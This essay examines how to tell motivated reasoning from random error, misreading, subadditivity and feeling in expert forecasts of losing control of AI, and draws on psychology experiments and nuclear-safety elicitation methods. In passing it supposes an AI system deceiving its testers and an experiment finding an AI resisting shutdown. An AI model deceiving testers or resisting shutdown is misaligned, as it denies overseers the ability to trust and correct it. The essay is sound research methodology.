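People often contradict themselves for no reason. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked respondents the same two-option question twice within one survey, with several similar questions in between. Most of the questions were choices between imaginary political candidates. Nothing had happened in the meantime to change anyone's mind, and respondents did not seem to notice the repetition. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered at random.

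If someone picks a particular option with probability p each time, the chance that their answer changes is 2p(1 − p). This rate would be 23% if everyone gave their usual answer about 87% of the time.

Inattention accounts for some of this. Respondents who spent two seconds on a question did no better than coin tossers, but those who took ten seconds or more still changed their answers about 22% of the time. When Jenke and King rewrote four questions from a national election survey to make them clearer, the instability did not fall significantly. Harder questions did make it worse. On a seven-point scale about environmental regulation, 53% of answers changed. (That figure isn't directly comparable with the 23%, since random choice among seven points would produce a change 86% of the time.)

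Some of the randomness remains even when people know the exact odds. In one experiment, Jenke and King told respondents that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being the better choice and asked them to vote in four separate races. The best strategy is to choose A every time, but 45% of respondents did not. Many people seem to spread their choices roughly in proportion to the odds.

The respondents were members of the public with little at stake, and most of the questions were about politics. AI experts may well give steadier answers about their own field. But the questions they face are harder than a choice between two candidates, and a single round can't show how steady their answers are.

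### Why honest experts don't average a gap of zero

When the same yes-or-no question appears twice, random changes cancel out. Someone who says yes 87% of the time is as likely to switch from yes to no as from no to yes. Errors in probability forecasts don't cancel out when the probabilities are small. An expert whose considered view is 1% can err downward by at most one percentage point, but upward by as much as 99. An average gap other than zero therefore doesn't necessarily point to a bias.

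Suppose a group of experts has no motive to bias their forecasts. On reflection, they believe that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, that people have a 4% chance of losing control if it does, and that there is no risk otherwise, so they put the overall risk at 2%. But on each question, each expert has a one in ten chance of answering 50% out of haste or confusion.

- The average direct estimate of the risk is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%.
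- The average estimate of the risk if AGI arrives is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 50% = 8.6%. Half of this, 4.3%, is the average implied risk.
- The average signed gap is 6.8 − 4.3 = +2.5 points.

Suppose the survey instead splits the 2% into five mutually exclusive ways of losing control, each of which the experts consider 0.4% likely. With the same carelessness, the average answer for each is 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.36%. The five add up to 26.8%, so the average gap is 6.8 − 26.8 = −20 points.

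An analyst who expected a gap of zero would diagnose alarmism from one set of questions and complacency from the other, even though the experts and their beliefs are the same. Medians help, because the median gap is zero in both cases, but they can hide a motive that affects only a minority. The analyst has to measure the gap that unmotivated people produce on questions with the same structure and similar probabilities, and then check whether the experts' gap differs from it.

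### Misread questions

Asking a question twice exposes random slips, but not a misreading that the respondent repeats. Jenke and King give the example of adding the word "baby" to a question about abortion. The new wording might shift many answers, but it would shift them both times, so the share of answers that differ between the first and second asking would stay about the same.

The expert with the gap of −9.8 points may have taken "losing control" to mean a permanent loby all of humanity in the direct question, but the escape of a single system in the question about a world with AGI. If so, the answers of 3% and 20% don't conflict. The gap would reappear every time the expert took the survey and would have nothing to do with the shares. Researchers can check for this by asking experts to restate the question in their own words or to describe the least dramatic event that would count.

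A misreading that everyone shares doesn't matter much in a comparison between groups, because it shifts both groups' estimates in the same way. But if groups with different motives read the question differently, the difference in their estimates can be mistaken for bias. People who build AI systems may take "control" to mean an engineering property, such as whether a system shuts down on command, while people who study politics may take it to mean who holds power. The builders could then give lower estimates than the political scientists without being any more biased.

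### Parts that outweigh the whole

People also tend to give an event a lower probability when they judge it as a whole than when they judge its parts separately and the estimates are added. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler describe an experiment on causes of death in the United States. One group estimated, on average, a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes. Other participants gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes, which averaged 22%, 18% and 33%, for a total of 73%.

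Psychologists call this pattern subadditivity. Tversky and Koehler propose that people judge an event's probability by how much evidence its description brings to mind. "Natural causes" brings fewer examples to mind than a list of those causes does. When there are only two alternatives, such as an event and its opposite, people's probabilities usually add up to about 100%, so the error grows as an event is split into more pieces.

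Treating the 58% as a direct estimate and the 73% as an implied one gives a signed gap of −15 points. This gap is larger than the AI expert's and has the same sign, but the participants had no obvious reason to want natural deaths to be rare.

Subadditivity is a serious problem for checks on AI risk forecasts, because the natural way to obtain an implied estimate is to ask about the parts, such as misuse by terrorists, a failed safety test or an arms race between states. Almost everyone's direct estimate will then look too low. An analyst using this method to look for complacency among developers would seem to find it, but would seem to find it among safety researchers too. The expert with the gap of −9.8 answered a question with only two branches, AGI or no AGI, so subadditivity may explain less of that gap. The branches still prompted the expert to picture a world with AGI, which the direct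 question did not.

### Liking and disliking a technology

A feeling can push linked forecasts in the same direction as a wish would. When people rate technologies and activities, they usually say that those with high benefits have low risks, and the reverse. But in reality risk and benefit probably rise together, because people rarely tolerate a dangerous technology that does no good. In *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship Between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit* (1994), Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic traced the pattern to people's overall evaluation of each technology. Those who approved of something rated it both useful and safe.

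*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson, 2000) reports two experiments testing the explanation that people judge risk and benefit from one overall feeling of liking or disliking, a habit called the affect heuristic. In one experiment, some participants rated hazards under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis. The inverse relationship between risk and benefit became stronger. In the other, participants read about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. The text described either the technology's benefits or its risks as high or low. Information about benefits tended to change people's ratings of the risks, and vice versa. For instance, readers who learned that nuclear power was very useful came to think it safer.

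Some readers may have reasonably guessed that a very useful technology would attract money for safety, rather than relying on a feeling. The time-pressure result is harder to explain by such a guess.

An AI expert who likes the technology may forecast large benefits and a small risk without wanting any particular answer. Feelings about AI can also make an expert's answers incoherent, because a direct question about losing control of AI is more likely to prompt a gut response than a drier question about the chance of AGI by 2040. An enthusiast's direct estimate of the risk would then be too low compared with their other answers, and a pessimist's would be too high.

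Feelings and motives overlap, and people who build AI probably like it as well as profit from it. But news about AI's benefits should change an expert's feelings even if the expert stands to gain nothing, while a motive should change when the expert's stake does, even if the expert has learned nothing about AI. Time to reflect should also weaken the influence of a gut response, but it may not weaken that of a motive, since motivated reasoners use the time to find supporting arguments.

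### A motive that leaves no clash

All these causes make unmotivated people look biased. The test can also miss a motivated expert, because someone who wants the overall risk to be 3% could lower their estimate for a world with AGI to match, which would leave no signed gap.

There is reason to think that people adjust their beliefs in this way. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, Little (2019) gives the example of someone who reads in a newspaper that a politician they like is corrupt. The reader wants to keep a high opinion of the politician and has no particular feelings about the newspaper. An honest newspaper would be unlikely to print such a story about a good politician, so the reader decides that the newspaper is biased. Little calls the belief about the politician a core belief, which the person cares about for its own sake. The belief about the newspaper is auxiliary, and the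 reader changes it to protect the core belief.

In Little's model, a person chooses the conclusion θ that maximizes

log f(θ | s) + v(θ)

where f(θ | s) is how plausible the conclusion is given the evidence s, and v(θ) is how much the person likes it. With v removed, the person picks the most plausible conclusion. With v included, they move toward a more pleasant one until the next step would cost more in plausibility than it gains in comfort. The conclusion θ can cover several beliefs at once, and plausibility depends on how well they fit together. The desire to be accurate therefore makes a motivated person more coherent, not less.

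According to the formula, wishes also shift a forecast more when the evidence is weaker. Suppose the evidence about when AGI will arrive forms a bell curve centered on 2045, and the expert's pleasure rises steadily as the date gets earlier. The shift is then proportional to the square of the curve's standard deviation. If a standard deviation of ten years makes the forecast two years earlier, a standard deviation of twenty years makes it eight years earlier.

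An AI expert who wants AI to be easy to control might start from the belief that it is and fit other beliefs around it. If an AI system deceived its testers, the expert could conclude that the test was unrealistic or that the testers wanted publicity. Neither conclusion is absurd, and both are consistent with a low estimate of the risk. A tired but impartial colleague who multiplied two numbers wrongly would do worse on a coherence check than this expert.

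The most capable reasoners don't seem to be especially good at bending their beliefs to fit a motive. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs after new information with an unbiased benchmark. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the benchmark, and there was little sign that their skill had magnified political bias. That benchmark was available because the experiment supplied the information, but nobody knows the unbiased answer for a forecast about 2050.

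### Why experiments struggle to isolate a motive

Psychologists can randomize what people read, which survey researchers studying AI experts usually can't. Even so, they have found it hard to show that a wish affected someone's reasoning. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticize the two standard designs. In one, everyone reads about the same study, but with a conclusion that either suits or offends their politics. In the other, everyone reads the same information, but it is attributed to either a friendly or a hostile party. If people judge the welcome version more favorably, researchers often infer that they were motivated. But changing the conclusion or the source changes both how welcome the information is and how believable it is given the reader's existing beliefs.

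A hypothetical calculation shows how large the confusion can be. A reader who is 90% sure that gun laws reduce murders comes across a study by unknown authors. The reader thinks the authors are equally likely to be reliable, meaning they are always right, or incompetent, meaning their conclusion is a coin toss.

- If the study finds that gun laws work, the chance that the authors are reliable is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%.
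- If the study finds that they don't, it is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or 17%.

The reader rates the same authors very differently depending on whether they agree with the reader, even though the reader has no wishes and has applied the rules of probability correctly.

James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019) argue in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* that partisans may disagree about climate change because they differ over which sources are credible, even if they all want to be accurate. Many scholars attribute the divide to motivated reasoning, but Druckman and McGrath argue that a large body of research fits both explanations equally well.

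The same objection applies to AI experts. A researcher who dismisses a report of dangerous behavior may be protecting a career, or may have seen twenty such reports turn out to be wrong. One way to separate these explanations is to vary the motive while holding everything else constant. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, reports that scholars now mostly agree that a test must do this, but argues that nobody has yet done it cleanly.

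### Trust in a message that carries no information

Another solution is to give people information from which an unmotivated person would learn nothing. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, asked Americans factual questions with numerical answers, such as the murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants gave a median guess, a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They were then told either that the true answer was higher than their guess or that it was lower. This message came from either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong, and participants estimated the chance that it came from True News.

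The method works because the median guess removes the problem of prior beliefs. The reader in the earlier calculation rated the authors at 64% or 17% because the reader began 90% sure. If the reader had begun at 50%, both ratings would have been 50%. A participant in Thaler's experiment has just said that "higher" and "lower" are equally likely, so neither message is evidence about its source. Someone who trusts "higher" more than "lower" must have a reason other than their prior belief.

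Thaler specified in advance which answers supporters of each party would want. For example, he expected Republicans to prefer a higher figure for the murder rate and Democrats a lower one. Among the 987 participants who passed the attention checks, those who preferred one party rated messages that matched their side's preferred answer as 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't (standard error 0.6). The effect was statistically significant on eight of nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. A preregistered replication a year later confirmed the main results.

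The experiment also included neutral questions, such as the latitude of the center of the United States. Participants trusted messages about these less than welcome political messages but more than unwelcome ones. The neutral questions are a useful comparison because people may have misunderstood the instructions or reported their medians badly, and such mistakes should affect neutral questions too.

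A difference of 9.1 points is moderate. If the ratings were centered on 50%, participants treated a welcome message as if it came with weak extra evidence of honesty, 1.2 times as likely to come from an honest source as from a dishonest one. That is enough to reinforce a mistaken belief, especially with repetition. Participants gave Fake News a 6.0-point higher chance of being true than True News, because the false messages tended to push them further in the direction they were already wrong.

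Thaler lists three earlier experiments that found people responding more to good news than to bad, and five that did not. Those experiments gave participants partly informative news. People generally respond too little to such news, whether it is good or bad, which makes a modest effect of motives hard to see.

The organizers can't send an AI expert a True News message about 2050, because they would have to know the answer. They could use the method on questions that already have answers the expert is unlikely to know, such as how often a particular model failed a safety test last year. Bias on these questions would show that the expert's wishes affect their reasoning about AI, but not how much those wishes affect a long-run forecast.

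### Giving people a side to argue

Researchers can also assign the motive at random, as Little and Nunnari (2025) did in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* Their test uses the order of information. Someone who follows the rules of probability ends up with the same belief whichever of two facts they learn first. A motivated person's belief may depend on the order, because a wish can distort only how they interpret what they read after acquiring it.

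In the first of two experiments, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered real ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents among politicians from both parties. Each participant saw a pair of supporters and a pair of opponents, arranged so that either their own party or the other one seemed to back the proposition. They also read a reason for or against it, some before seeing the politicians' positions and others after.

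Participants behaved in ways that researchers often treat as signs of motivated reasoning. On a 100-point scale, they rated reasons about ten points higher when the reasons matched their existing opinion. They also put their chance of voting for a proposition about 12 points higher when their own party backed it than when the other party did. If this were motivated reasoning, the endorsements should have had a larger effect when they came first, but the order made no detectable difference. The effect was 0.8 points smaller when they came first, with a standard error of 0.9. Participants seem to have treated party loyalty as a piece of evidence, rather than letting it change how they judged other evidence.

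The other experiment dropped the parties and assigned participants to write an argument for or against each proposition. A random half learned their side before reading four pieces of information, and the rest learned it afterward. All could win a bonus for a persuasive argument. Arguing for a proposition instead of against it raised participants' own support for it by 7.1 points among those who learned their side after reading, and the effect was 4.7 points larger among those who learned it before.

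These participants had already read everything, so biased reading can't explain the 7.1 points. Writing an argument may have persuaded them, or they may have wanted to seem consistent. The extra 4.7 points are better evidence of motivated reasoning. In an analysis Little and Nunnari had not planned in advance, about half of this order effect appeared while participants were still reading. Tests of whether they remembered the convenient information better found no significant difference.

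These results are compatible with Thaler's. Thaler asked about crime, guns and other issues on which partisans already had firm preferences, while Little and Nunnari needed propositions without a party label so that they could assign one. An endorsement seen a minute earlier may be too weak to make anyone care, although having to win an argument is evidently strong enough.

Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists are more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend so much time arguing. If so, the AI experts to worry about most would be those who regularly defend a position in public, on either side. But the participants were members of the public, and experts may have more knowledge they can use to resist a new argument.

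The method would miss a motive that shaped someone's initial beliefs but not how they handle new information, because such a motive would leave no order effect. Little and Nunnari consider this kind of motive almost impossible to detect with any design. They add that it does less harm in the long run, because enough shared evidence will eventually bring people's beliefs together. For forecasts about the coming decades, that evidence may arrive too late to help much.

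### Tetlock's tests of political experts

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's years of testing forecasts by 284 specialists in politics and economics on questions they cared about. Tetlock divided the specialists by thinking style and found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust all of them, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea.

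In one group of studies, experts judged the probability of a country's possible futures, such as Quebec leaving Canada, and then of more specific scenarios within each. The probabilities they gave rose as they considered more scenarios, until the total for mutually exclusive outcomes exceeded 100%. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2001) found the same tendency in judgments of the past. Experts thought the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had been more likely to end in war when they considered the different ways that could have happened than when they considered war as a single possibility.

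This result shows subadditivity in specialists too. Foxes were more susceptible than hedgehogs, even though they were the more accurate group, apparently because they found it easier to imagine each scenario coming true. That reason has little to do with wishes, so it would have been a mistake to take their inflated totals as a sign of motivated reasoning.

Tetlock used a different method to look for double standards in *Theory-Driven Reasoning About Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999). Specialists read about imaginary archival discoveries that bore on how history might have gone, for example in the Soviet Union. Tetlock kept the description of the research the same but reversed what the documents showed. The specialists found more fault with the research when the discovery contradicted their view. In the later book, hedgehogs applied the double standard more strongly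 than foxes.

This test could easily be run on AI experts by having half read that a careful experiment found an AI system resisting shutdown, and half that the same experiment found it complying. But Tappin and colleagues' objection to designs that change a study's conclusion applies in full, because an expert with good grounds for their view should be more suspicious of a surprising result. Tetlock recognized this difficulty and gave the hedgehogs' defense its own chapter.

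The studies of failed forecasts come closer to isolating a motive. Before the outcome was known, experts said how confident they were in their own view of the situation, how likely an event was if that view was right, and how likely it was if the main rival view was right. These three answers determine how much the experts should change their minds once they know the outcome.

For example, an expert is 80% confident in their view, which gives an event a 90% chance, while the rival view gives it 30%. If the event doesn't happen, the expert's confidence should fall to

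(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.08 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 36%.

An expert who lowers their estimate only to 70% has made less than a quarter of the change their own earlier answers require. Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts had failed changed their minds much less than they should have, and that hedgehogs changed least.

Some experts whose forecasts failed said that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, or that the conditions for their forecast had never come about. Others said that the event would still happen and only the date was wrong, that it had very nearly happened, or that politics is too unpredictable for one failure to mean much. A few said they had made the right mistake, since overestimating a threat is safer than underestimating it. When the Soviet Communist Party lost power in 1991, experts who had expected it to survive could point to the attempted coup that August, which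 might have succeeded.

Any one of these excuses may be correct, and a coup that narrowly fails is evidence that things could have gone the other way. But the experts used the excuses selectively, and that counts against them. Those whose forecasts had come true were much less inclined to say that they had almost been wrong. General stubbornness, or a belief that history is full of accidents, should have affected the experts who were right as much as those who were wrong.

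That comparison and the advance commitment together rule out more alternatives than the archive experiments do. An expert can't appeal to a strong prior belief, because the calculation already includes it. But failed forecasters may have honestly learned something that made their earlier answers obsolete. Wounded pride could also be the motive, in which case the results would be weak evidence of whether the experts had wanted their forecasts to come true.

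### Designing a test for AI forecasts

The possible causes of a signed gap lead to different predictions.

| Cause | If the expert answers again | On a neutral topic with matching questions | If only the expert's stake changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answering | The expert's gap varies, though the group average may not | Similar average gap | No change |
| Misread question | Same gap | Gap only if the confusing term appears there too | No change |
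| Subadditivity | Same gap | Similar gap | No change |
| Liking or disliking | Same gap while the feeling lasts | Gap only if the topic arouses a similar feeling | No change, unless the feeling changes too |
| Motive | Same gap while the wish lasts | No gap beyond the usual one | Gap moves in the direction of the new stake |

To test for a motive convincingly, researchers need to state the expected direction in advance, ask the same questions twice, include a neutral topic and compare people whose stakes differ or change. The neutral questions need as many parts as the AI questions and probabilities of about the same size, because both affect the gap that unmotivated people produce. For AI researchers, the neutral topic might be the chance that a solar storm disables a national power grid, since they presumably have no professional interest in the answer.

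Suppose that experts with a large financial stake in AI have an average gap of −9 points on the AI questions and −5 on the solar storm, the neutral topic. Experts without such a stake average −6 and −5. The stakeholders' gap is four points lower on AI than on the solar storm, and the other experts' gap is one point lower, so the financial motive can explain at most three of the stakeholders' nine points.

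An effect of three points is hard to detect. If the difference between an expert's two gaps typically varies by 15 points from person to person, a comparison of 100 stakeholders with 100 others has a standard error of 2.1 points. That is too large to distinguish the effect from chance. With 400 in each group, the standard error falls to 1.1 points, which would be small enough to show the effect clearly. For a single expert, even a much larger gap would prove little.

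The remaining three points could also reflect who buys shares in AI companies, since people who already think AI is safe are more likely to invest. Randomly assigning experts a side to argue would avoid this problem, as it did for Little and Nunnari. But it would show only that a new motive can change experts' forecasts, not that existing motives already had. To learn about existing motives, researchers would need to ask the same experts the same linked questions before and after their stakes change, for instance when they join or leave an AI company.

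## How nuclear safety studies elicit and check expert judgment

Engineers who assess nuclear accidents also need probabilities for events that almost never happen. They can't run repeated meltdowns to measure how often containment buildings crack, and a site may go thousands of years between damaging earthquakes. *Expert opinion in risk analysis*, a paper on the methods US regulators developed in the 1980s, explains that when events are too rare or severe to study directly, the best information comes from the experts who have studied them. Many of those experts work for companies that build or run reactors, so they have a stake in the answer. AI forecasting also has little data and experts with a stake in the answer, and nuclear safety researchers have spent decades developing procedures to deal with both problems. A procedure of this kind is called a structured expert elicitation if it documents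 how experts gave their probabilities and how analysts combined them.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The first large assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400). A team led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen worked out which sequences of failures could melt a reactor's core, and estimated the probability of each sequence from the probabilities of the individual failures. Where the team had no records of a failure, it used judgment. The team concluded that a reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt in any year.

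A committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1978 the committee reported that it couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the error bounds were "greatly understated". The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary the following year. A coherence check would not have found the understated error bounds, since overconfident probabilities can be coherent.

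In 1990 the NRC published *Severe Accident Risks*, a new assessment of five power plants better known as NUREG-1150. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* credits the new procedure for using expert judgment partly to the Lewis committee's criticism and partly to reviewers of a 1987 draft. In *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems*, Ralph Keeney and Detlof von Winterfeldt fault the draft because most of its experts were in-house specialists or members of the project team. For the second attempt, the project recruited about 40 experts from universities, consulting firms and national laboratories, who gave about 1,000 probability distributions.

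### How NUREG-1150 worked

*Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* (Harper, Breeding and colleagues, 1990) divides the procedure into ten steps, which usually took a panel three meetings over about three months. The analysts first chose the questions, mainly about quantities that were very uncertain, could change the estimated risk and had no accepted data, such as the amount of hydrogen that overheated fuel would produce inside the reactor vessel. The panels could add or drop questions.

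The project aimed to exclude anyone with a stake in the findings and to include people with practical experience, but these aims conflicted. Harper and colleagues list nine panelists, including employees of Westinghouse, which makes reactors; the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund; and the NRC itself. Harper and colleagues acknowledge that not every expert met every criterion. The project instead balanced each panel by including people from industry, universities, and the NRC and its contractors.

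Decision analysts then spent half a day teaching the panelists to express what they knew as probability distributions. The analysts warned the panelists about overconfidence and had them practice on almanac questions with known answers. *Expert Estimation of Human Error Probabilities in Nuclear Power Plant Operations* (Stillwell, Seaver and Schwartz, 1982) reviews experiments on this kind of training. In one, students gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time. The ranges missed 39% of the time in the first weekly session. By the fourth, after the students had seen their earlier results, the miss rate had fallen to 12%, which still showed overconfidence.

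After the training, the staff presented the questions and suggested ways to break them into parts. The experts then had one to four months to try their own breakdowns, run calculations and look for data. At the last meeting they explained their methods to one another but kept their numbers to themselves, because people tend to drift toward a group's answer without noticing. Each expert then gave probabilities in a private session, usually with two analysts, one trained in elicitation and one who knew the technical subject.

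The analysts combined the parts into a distribution for each expert and averaged the distributions with equal weights. The project then asked each expert to review a written account of their own reasoning and numbers. A few never replied, and the project counted this as approval.

Unlike the nuclear safety studies, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offered participants bonuses for giving persuasive reasons. These bonuses bring out more arguments but also give people a position to defend.

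### Where inconsistency comes to light

An analyst in a private session with an expert can notice that two answers conflict and ask about it immediately. Stillwell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had their inconsistencies pointed out this way then did better on other estimates. They also recommend asking for more judgments than necessary, since the extra ones show how consistent the expert is.

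Suppose an expert says that a reactor operator is twice as likely to misread a gauge as to skip a step, and three times as likely to skip a step as to open the wrong valve. These two ratios imply that the operator is six times as likely to misread a gauge as to open the wrong valve. If the analyst also asks for that third ratio, the expert may give a different number.

Stillwell and colleagues describe an index of inconsistency for such ratios, devised by the mathematician Thomas Saaty:

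index = (λ − n) ÷ (n − 1)

Here n is the number of events and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of ratios, which equals n if the ratios agree perfectly. Under Saaty's rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 is acceptable. If the expert's third ratio is nine instead of six, the index is only 0.009. The rule is lenient, since even a ratio of 22 would pass.

NUREG-1150 also removed some inconsistencies through its calculations. The expert whose answers implied a 12.8% risk of losing control of AI gave a direct estimate of 3%. Analysts following NUREG-1150 would calculate the 12.8% from the expert's other answers and might never ask for a direct estimate. The expert would see the result at the review stage and, if it looked too high, could change one of those answers and explain why.

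This method is a sensible way to get a usable number, but it can hide motivated reasoning, because the expert could adjust the parts until they produced a total the expert liked. To measure the size and direction of the gap between the direct estimate and the calculated total, the analysts would have to ask for the direct estimate before showing the calculation, and keep both the original and revised answers.

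Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, find mixed evidence on whether breaking a question into parts improves the answer. Errors in many small estimates may cancel out, but the breakdown itself may be wrong, and experts may misunderstand which part they are estimating.

Very small probabilities need special care. When Tregoning, Abramson and Scott asked a panel how often pipes in US reactors would break, the experts compared each kind of break with a base case instead of judging tiny frequencies directly. An NRC review praised the project for keeping each expert's answers consistent while preserving the differences between experts. The reviewer expected the method of averaging the experts' estimates to affect the resulting standards most.

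### Two earthquake studies that disagreed

In the 1980s two organizations used expert panels to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did this for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute did it for the utilities. At many sites, Livermore's average hazard estimate was much higher. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), set up to resolve questions about the methods, concluded in 1997 that many of the main pitfalls in such studies were procedural rather than technical.

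One cause of the difference was a single member of Livermore's five-person panel on ground shaking, whose model predicted much stronger shaking than the others did. One such expert can heavily affect an average. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and the fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. With equal weights, the average is about 1 in 4,800. The SSHAC report argues that an outlier on a panel of five might properly get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5 if few people in the wider field share that view. That would lower the average to about 1 in 50,000, roughly a tenth of the equal-weight average.

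SSHAC's solution was to separate the people who argue for a model from those who judge it. A proponent defends a particular model. An evaluator weighs all the models, including any that he or she has defended in the past. An integrator combines the evaluations into a distribution that is supposed to represent what the informed technical community thinks. The amount of work depends on how contested and important the question is:

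| SSHAC level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| 1 | An integrator reviews the literature and data |
| 2 | The integrator also consults proponents and data specialists |
| 3 | The integrators bring proponents and specialists together in workshops |
| 4 | Several evaluators each make their own assessment, and a facilitator combines them |

At the higher levels, peer reviewers follow the project from the start instead of reading a finished report. The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) adapts this approach to other subjects, drawing on three pilot projects. Under the guidance, the aim is to represent the "center, body, and range" of the technical community's views, including those of people outside the panel.

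Separating the roles makes advocacy visible. A developer who thinks AI will be easy to control could present the case as a proponent, and evaluators would question it without having to guess whether the developer was being neutral. But evaluators may also favor positions they have defended in the past. In Little and Nunnari's experiment, people who argued for a randomly assigned side became more favorable to it, and an evaluator who has defended a model for twenty years has spent far longer arguing for one side. SSHAC also gives the integrator a lot of power. In the example above, an integrator who wants the hazard to be low can cut the estimate by 90% by deciding that one expert is unrepresentative. Peer reviewers are the main protection against this, but they are less useful if they want the same result as the integrator.

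### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by their performance on a test. In his classical model, developed in the late 1980s, experts answer the questions of interest along with seed questions, whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert usually gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. The true value should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, above the 95th percentile 5% of the time, and in each of the two intervals between them 45% of the time.

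Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, set out the calculation. For n seed questions, the analyst compares the observed share s in each of the four ranges with the expected share p:

test statistic = 2n × Σ s ln(s/p)

A chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom then gives the expert's statistical accuracy, which is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Informativeness measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are, compared with an even spread over a range slightly wider than needed to cover the true value and all the panel's answers. An expert's weight is proportional to statistical accuracy multiplied by informativeness. Analysts often give no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff.

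In this invented example, three experts answer ten seed questions.

| Expert | True values in the four ranges | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 80% |
| Bold | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 2 | 20% |
| Very bold | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 3 | under 1% |

The very bold expert gives the most precise answers, but six of the ten true values fall outside the expert's 5th to 95th percentile range. Differences in statistical accuracy are usually much larger than differences in informativeness, so precision can't make up for poor accuracy, and this expert has almost no influence. With only ten questions, though, the chi-squared approximation is rough. Nane and Cooke consider it good enough only to detect large differences between experts, which they say are usually present.

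The Brier score would sometimes rank experts differently. Nane and Cooke imagine two forecasters who each give chances of rain from 5% to 95% on 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5% of the days given a 5% chance, on 15% of those given 15%, and so on. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days given any chance below 50% and on 99% of the rest. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but gets a much better Brier score, 0.18 against 0.34 on a scale from 0 (best) to 2. Nane and Cooke see this as a problem with the score, though someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would prefer the second forecaster.

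### How well the weights predict

A fair test of performance weights uses questions that analysts didn't use to set them. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) ran this test on 49 studies, in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions on subjects from food poisoning to volcanoes. It repeatedly set the weights with 80% of a study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If neither method were better, the chance of a result this lopsided would be about 1 in 5 million.

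The advantage of performance weights came from more precise forecasts. Their average statistical accuracy on the held-out questions was a little lower, at 0.43 against 0.54. The weights worked best when a panel had one very good expert who received all the weight, which is risky if that expert also has the largest stake in the answer.

How analysts combine experts' forecasts also affects accuracy. Cooke and colleagues give the example of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their median estimates was 533, but the true number was 200. Combining the experts' whole distributions and then taking the median gave a figure close to 200, even with equal weights. Across all the studies, the error from averaging the medians was typically 1.46 times the error from taking the median of the equally weighted combination, and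 1.65 times the error from taking the median of the best performance-weighted combination.

Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges can be even worse. If one expert gives a range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, the result is a narrow range of 5 to 6, which lies entirely outside both experts' ranges. The same problem could arise in surveys of AI timelines that average the early and late dates respondents give.

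Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe object that seed questions may reward the wrong skill. In Rae and Alexander's account, they argue that someone who knows little about a subject but expresses uncertainty well can outscore a real authority, and that this skill may not carry over to the questions of interest. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and sees no reason it wouldn't carry over. The 49 studies support Cooke on questions similar to the seed questions, but they can't show whether someone who gives good ranges for next year's AI benchmark scores will also give a good probability of losing control of AI by 2050.

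Nane and Cooke found another limit when they analyzed 6,761 forecasts from the same 49 studies. For each forecast, they recorded the percentile of the expert's distribution at which the true value fell. In a 2018 elicitation on ice sheets, differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in these percentiles, while differences between experts explained less than 2%. The average percentile ranged from 40% to 57% across experts, but from 11% to 95% across questions. On some questions, nearly all the experts erred in the same direction, so no choice of weights could have helped much.

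The small differences between averages suggest that few of these experts consistently guessed higher or lower than their colleagues, as they might have if a strong personal wish had pushed most of their answers the same way. The experts weren't necessarily equally good, because an overconfident expert whose true values land equally often at the 1st and 99th percentiles has the same average as a well-calibrated one.

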